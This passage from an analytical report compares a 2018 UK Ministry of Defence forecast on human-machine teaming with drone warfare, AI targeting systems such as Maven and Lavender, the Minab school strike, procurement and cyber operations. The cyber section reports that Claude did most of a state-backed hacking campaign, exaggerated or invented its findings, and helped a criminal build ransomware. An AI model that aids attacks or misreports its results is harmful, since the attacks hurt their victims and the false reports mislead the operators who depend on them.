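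All this is consistent with "teams, not full autonomy", but does not confirm it. Testing it would require a force that takes people out of most decisions, and neither side in Ukraine has fielded one. People may still choose the targets because they choose better, or only because the software is not yet good or cheap enough to replace them. The war provides clearer evidence that people can use cheap drones to defeat opponents in expensive vehicles.

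Human operators are also doing less of the work. A pilot who steers a drone by cable controls it for the whole flight, while one who marks a target and then hands control to software contributes a few seconds of judgement. If software also takes over the search, the ministry could still call the result a team, but the person would mainly decide where and when to launch.

### British policy and the UN talks

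British policy now focuses less on the word "autonomous" and more on the part that people play. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry's 2022 policy on military AI, rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It did not require a person to approve every shot. Setting limits in advance may be enough, because a ship under missile attack may have to fire faster than anyone can react.

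This is more useful than the demanding 2018 definition because it applies to existing weapons. It is also flexible, because the ministry decides what each context requires. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

Paragraph 4.21 of the 2018 note gives one reason for the ministry's reluctance. Lawmakers in Nevada had defined an autonomous car as one that used AI in place of human decisions. They found that this also restricted ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes, and soon repealed the law. The ministry took this as a warning against regulating machines before anyone understands them. It added that some highly automated weapons might one day follow the laws of war better than people do, which could make it hard for a state to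 justify not using them (4.22).

The UK Government now uses "autonomous" more freely than it did in 2018, when the Ministry of Defence reserved the word for machines that understand a commander's intent. The Government's 2026 investment plan promises "autonomous fighter jets", autonomous minehunters and armed autonomous drones. Readers can no longer tell from the word alone whether a person will choose the target.

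International talks have gone slowly. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a result. Under its current mandate, it is to draft elements of a possible agreement, which need not be binding, and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A year before that deadline, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution urging the group to complete this work with a view to future negotiations. Five states voted against it, including the United States and Russia, whose support any effective agreement would need.

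### What Britain is buying

Britain's spending plans show how far the government believes the forecast. The Defence Investment Plan allocates just over £5 billion of its £298 billion over four years, or about 1.7%, to autonomous systems. That share is small partly because the total includes pay, housing and nuclear submarines. The £5 billion is equivalent to about 7% of the £76.1 billion for maritime, land, air and munitions programmes.

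| Programme | Four-year spending |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed ships and submarines for the "Hybrid Navy" | At least £1.3bn |
| Autonomous minehunting | £1.1bn |
| Inexpensive, expendable systems and weapons for land forces | £400m |
| Army surveillance drones (Project CORVUS) | £310m |
| Uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters | £300m |
| Armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters (Project NYX) | £220m |
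| Low-cost one-way attack drones and munitions | At least £210m |
| Ground robots | £150m |
| *For comparison: new crewed fighter with Japan and Italy* | *£8.6bn* |

The government writes in the plan that "cheap, massed, precise systems now dominate", but most of this money is for other things. The two programmes it describes as inexpensive or low-cost come to about £610 million. That would be enough for 1.2 million drones at £500 each, or six months' supply at Ukraine's rate of use. Project NYX will deliver up to 24 drones by 2030, at about £9 million each including development. A country at peace has good reason not to stockpile drones that may soon be out of date, but it then needs factories that can produce them quickly in a war.

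The navy is making the largest change. It has dropped its planned large destroyer, the Type 83, in favour of at least six crewed Common Combat Vessels. Each will act as the "central brain" for uncrewed ships that carry missiles and radar. This is close to the human-machine team that the ministry described in 2018, with people directing machines from a smaller number of crewed ships.

The case against the plan is that it gives up capability now for machines that may arrive late or work badly. A destroyer carries its radar, missiles and crew in one hull, while the new system has to pass data between several ships over links that an enemy will try to jam. The navy expects only a prototype of the uncrewed missile ship by 2030, and its air-defence destroyers will retire from 2035. The army has less time because it will begin retiring its Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters in 2027, while the new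 surveillance drones are due by 2029 and the armed ones by 2030.

The government replies that the plan it inherited was unaffordable and relied on too few large crewed ships. It says it has offset each cut with an investment, and it is keeping Apache helicopters and Challenger 3 tanks because land forces must be able to seize and hold ground in all conditions. It also calls artillery the most dependable weapon in all weathers, a claim supported by the fog near Kramatorsk. Its reply is more convincing for the navy, which is giving up a ship that existed only as a concept, than for the army, which faces a gap of two or three years.

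Keeping both kinds of equipment closely follows the 2018 advice. The ministry wrote that massed cheap systems would not be best in every case and that Britain would need "the few and capable and the cheap and many in the right mix", though nobody has yet shown what that mix is.

### Buying faster

The ministry wrote that armed forces would need shorter equipment life cycles and far more agile procurement to benefit from the cheap mass it forecast (paragraph 2.26). The British government says the innovation cycle in Ukraine and Iran now takes weeks.

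Britain was slow to act on the note's advice. When Labour took office in 2024, 47 of the 49 major defence projects were late or over budget. The ministry launched a new purchasing system only in April 2026, almost eight years after the note. The system has different routes for large platforms, upgrades and fast-changing technology. More than 300 purchases have used at least one of the faster contracting routes, but that figure doesn't measure how soon soldiers receive the equipment.

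Two other changes may matter more. A new Uncrewed Systems Taskforce is meant to field equipment "in weeks not years", and the government has left some money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated so it can buy technology that does not exist yet. Both depend on ministers keeping to the plan, but by September 2026 Britain had a new prime minister and had replaced the defence secretary who signed it (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026).

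## AI in headquarters, targeting and cyber operations

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence expected military headquarters to change because sensors were collecting more data than people could read. One Reaper drone flight already produced enough data to fill 20 to 40 laptops.

In 2018, British headquarters had large staffs in fixed places, and their heavy computer systems made them easy to attack and hard to move. In paragraphs 2.8 to 2.13, the ministry forecast that existing machine learning could take over much of the work of collecting and sorting information. Later, software agents would filter all incoming information, warn commanders of emerging problems, suggest plans and model how an enemy might respond. Headquarters would need fewer people and could become a largely virtual service that commanders reach from their vehicles. The ministry also expected the pace of fighting to discourage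 senior officers from meddling in small tactical decisions (paragraph 3.12).

Human-Machine Teaming warned of two main dangers. One was that a headquarters built on software depends on its networks, so staff must practise working without them, and on data that an enemy could doctor (2.14). The other was that filtering could leave only one choice that looked rational, "leading to the illusion of a human made decision" (4.19).

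### What targeting software does

Armies now use decision-support systems most visibly to find targets. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how Maven combined hundreds of intelligence sources during the 2026 war, with Anthropic's language model Claude as an additional reasoning layer. Israel has used Gospel, which suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender, which rates people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine for an April 2024 article.

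| System | What goes in | What comes out | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Satellite images, drone video and other intelligence | A prioritised list of suggested targets | The target and the strike |
| Gospel | Intelligence about buildings and sites | Suggested buildings to attack | The target and the strike |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on people in Gaza | A rating of how likely each person is to be a militant | Whether to treat the person as a target |

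All three leave the final decision to a person, so each forms a human-machine team in the ministry's sense. They differ from earlier methods mainly in speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said that AI produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Over 38 days they struck 13,000 in total, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, credited AI with cutting tasks from hours or days to seconds.

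The clearest benefit was in getting threat warnings to aircrews, not in choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to crews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false alarm may send a crew on a detour, which is much less serious than bombing the wrong building.

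### Whether headquarters are shrinking

The best evidence of staff savings comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven software. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 20 soldiers using Maven matched the efficiency of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

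A hundredfold saving in one cell doesn't show that whole headquarters are shrinking. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). This suggests that commands are mainly giving the software to more of their existing staff, though staffs could still be getting smaller. In Europe, two NATO centres were still looking for practical ways to bring human-machine teams into higher headquarters in late 2025, according to JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025).

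The savings also leave less time for judgement. Maven's long-term goal is to help a commander make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Not every tactical decision is a strike, but 72 seconds is very little time to question a recommendation.

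### When approval becomes a formality

Lavender is the case with the most specific figures. Abraham's sources said the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve the whole list in about five working weeks. The sources also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean roughly 3,700 people on a list of that length.

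The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Its rules may well have required this, but Abraham's sources were describing what officers did under pressure, so a written rule cannot settle the disagreement.

No comparable figure for review time in the Iran war is public. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the time available was "exceedingly small". Cooper presented the same speed as an advantage, saying AI helped leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react.

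How much review an AI's suggestions need depends partly on their accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Quick approval would have been a poor safeguard at those error rates, though image recognition has probably improved since then.

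### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children; other counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States was still investigating the strike and that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

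The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the fullest accounts rely on anonymous officials. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. American records still listed the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

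Other officials blame people, not AI, for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who saw only the older information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a person made the final decision.

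These accounts are compatible, since the record was wrong before Maven used it and the software helped turn that old human error into a strike recommendation within minutes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by false assumptions.

Minab also differs from the ministry's scenario in paragraph 4.19. The Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts that the intelligence needed checking again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. If so, those commanders had a reason to hesitate and knowingly chose speed, which made their decision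 a real one. The illusion better describes the position of staff below them, who may have seen only an outdated label and a recommendation to attack.

The case also complicates the forecast that senior officers would step back from tactical detail. No senior officer can study 1,000 targets in a day, but a few commanders could waive a check that applied to many of those targets.

US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help if the new checks use fresh evidence, such as recent satellite images. A second program that reads the same outdated record will probably repeat the mistake. In a related 2018 footnote, the ministry expected machines to detect deception by comparing different kinds of assessment.

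A military has to look for its mistakes to learn from them. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, though an official said the separate investigation had replaced it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the United States began trying early versions of its targeting AI there, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The number and type of strikes also affect civilian harm, so the rise does not prove that the software caused the harm, but it does weaken any claim that AI has already made targeting safer.

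AI sped up decisions, as the ministry had expected, but faster targeting did not win the war. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein criticises leaders for mistaking the number of strikes for progress towards victory.

### Britain's targeting web

Britain is building its own version of these systems. The main targeting programme is the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, the people who decide and the weapons they use across all the armed forces. The UK Government has allocated money to it and related programmes for the four years to 2029/30:

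| Programme | Purpose | Four-year spending |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Backbone | Networks, data and computing for all the armed forces | £5.5bn |
| Digital Targeting Web | Links between sensors, commanders and weapons | £1.8bn |
| Project ASGARD | Faster army strikes using drones, vehicles and AI | £370m |
| Taskforce RAID | Rapid delivery of AI to military users | £100m |
| Project FRONTIER and related work | Decision-support software at all levels of secrecy | £100m |
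| AI for army commanders | Faster and better decisions on land | £80m |

ASGARD is the furthest along, and British forces in Estonia already use it. The government says it has reduced the time they take to detect, decide and strike, but gives no figure. Taskforce RAID, announced in June 2026, works in sprints of six to nine months and reports directly to the head of the armed forces. Two of its four tasks, automating planning and combining intelligence, come almost directly from the 2018 forecast.

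In its 2025 defence review the government promised to deliver the targeting web in 2027, but under the 2026 plan it is due to reach full operating capability only between 2030 and 2035. An early version could still be ready in 2027. The government expects to spend at least £17 billion on the web and the Digital Backbone between 2030 and 2035.

The slowest progress has been on data. In 2018 the ministry complained that much of its data was fragmented or locked inside systems that suppliers controlled (1.14), and it made its plans for smaller headquarters conditional on modernising those systems. Eight years later the government is still promising to "replace fragmented services and networks", with £420 million for the underlying connections. Software cannot advise commanders well if it cannot read their records, and Minab showed that the records must also be current. Britain has therefore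 begun to build the headquarters the ministry forecast without first modernising the systems they depend on.

### Cyber attacks by unskilled attackers

The ministry thought cyber operations would change first, because computer networks already run on code and software can attack them without needing batteries, radio links or a way to move (2.15). In 2018, the most capable intruders were skilled teams who patiently searched a network for weaknesses. AI would automate the search, and only defenders who also used AI would be able to keep up.

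The ministry forecast that unskilled attackers could use bought or stolen AI "by 2020 or soon thereafter" (2.17). This was its only claim with a date, and it came true about five years late. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal with little technical skill had used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and had sold it for $400 to $1,200. Unskilled criminals could already rent ransomware before 2018, but the people selling it had needed technical skill.

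That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign showed that AI could do most of an attacker's work, but it is weaker evidence of what unskilled attackers could do with AI, because a state-backed group ran it.

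Evidence on that point came in April 2026, when Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff with no formal security training had asked it to look for serious software flaws overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning. Anthropic initially limited the model to selected organisations so they could fix their own software first. By then, people with access to the best models largely no longer needed specialist skills to develop such attacks, and companies' control over access mattered more.

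The ministry was less accurate about how attackers would get the AI. It predicted a thriving black market in stolen systems (2.19), but the group in the 2025 espionage campaign used a commercial service. Its forecast about defence has been more accurate, since Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence from that campaign. The ministry saw no obvious stable winner between attack and defence (2.18), and there still isn't one. Britain plans to spend £2.5 billion on cyber and electronic warfare over four years.

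The same chapter forecast that convincing fake images would weaken trust in real ones (2.22). After the strike on the school in Minab, President Donald Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments there could be "AI generated", Cohen reports. EconoTimes illustrated its article on the strike with a labelled AI-generated picture of the ruined school. People who see both the claim and the picture have good reason to be unsure whether a photograph is real.

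### Who supplies the AI

The ministry expected private companies to own the best AI, and armed forces to struggle for access to it except in a national crisis (1.7). It noted that some Western firms had publicly refused military work. Google became the best-known example weeks later, in June 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System. Employees had protested after reporters revealed the work in March. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

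By 2026 the argument was about who sets the terms for selling AI to armed forces, and no longer about whether to sell it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

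The next day the United States attacked Iran while Claude was still part of its main targeting system. The government had allowed months to phase out the model, because armed forces cannot quickly remove software that their staff use every day. Anthropic sued, and in March a judge in California blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

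Each side had a serious argument. A military that depends on a supplier's permission could lose a tool during a war, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But there is little law on military AI, and a company knows more than its customers about where its model fails. The ministry foresaw this dependence, but not that a government might punish a supplier for setting conditions. Britain could face similar disputes because it buys from American firms. In December 2025 the ministry gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition, although it had earlier complained about data being locked inside suppliers' systems.

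The ministry was right that AI companies would become targets for theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. A month later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Copying a model in this way is harder to prevent than the theft the ministry had in mind, because it does not require stealing the model's code.

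The ministry called a chronic shortage of skilled people the major strategic issue for every country and technology company (1.11). Companies were then buying start-ups for $5 million to $10 million per expert, and the ministry admitted that defence would struggle to compete. The shortage remains, but officials now worry at least as much about computing power. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres. The British government also calls computing power a critical limit.

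Evidence on Britain's own skills is discouraging. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee found the country's defence AI sector underdeveloped. In the 2026 plan the government promises to develop the Defence AI Centre and to "identify, attract and train the people we need", but it does not say how much it will spend on that promise, although it sets aside £290 million for nuclear skills.
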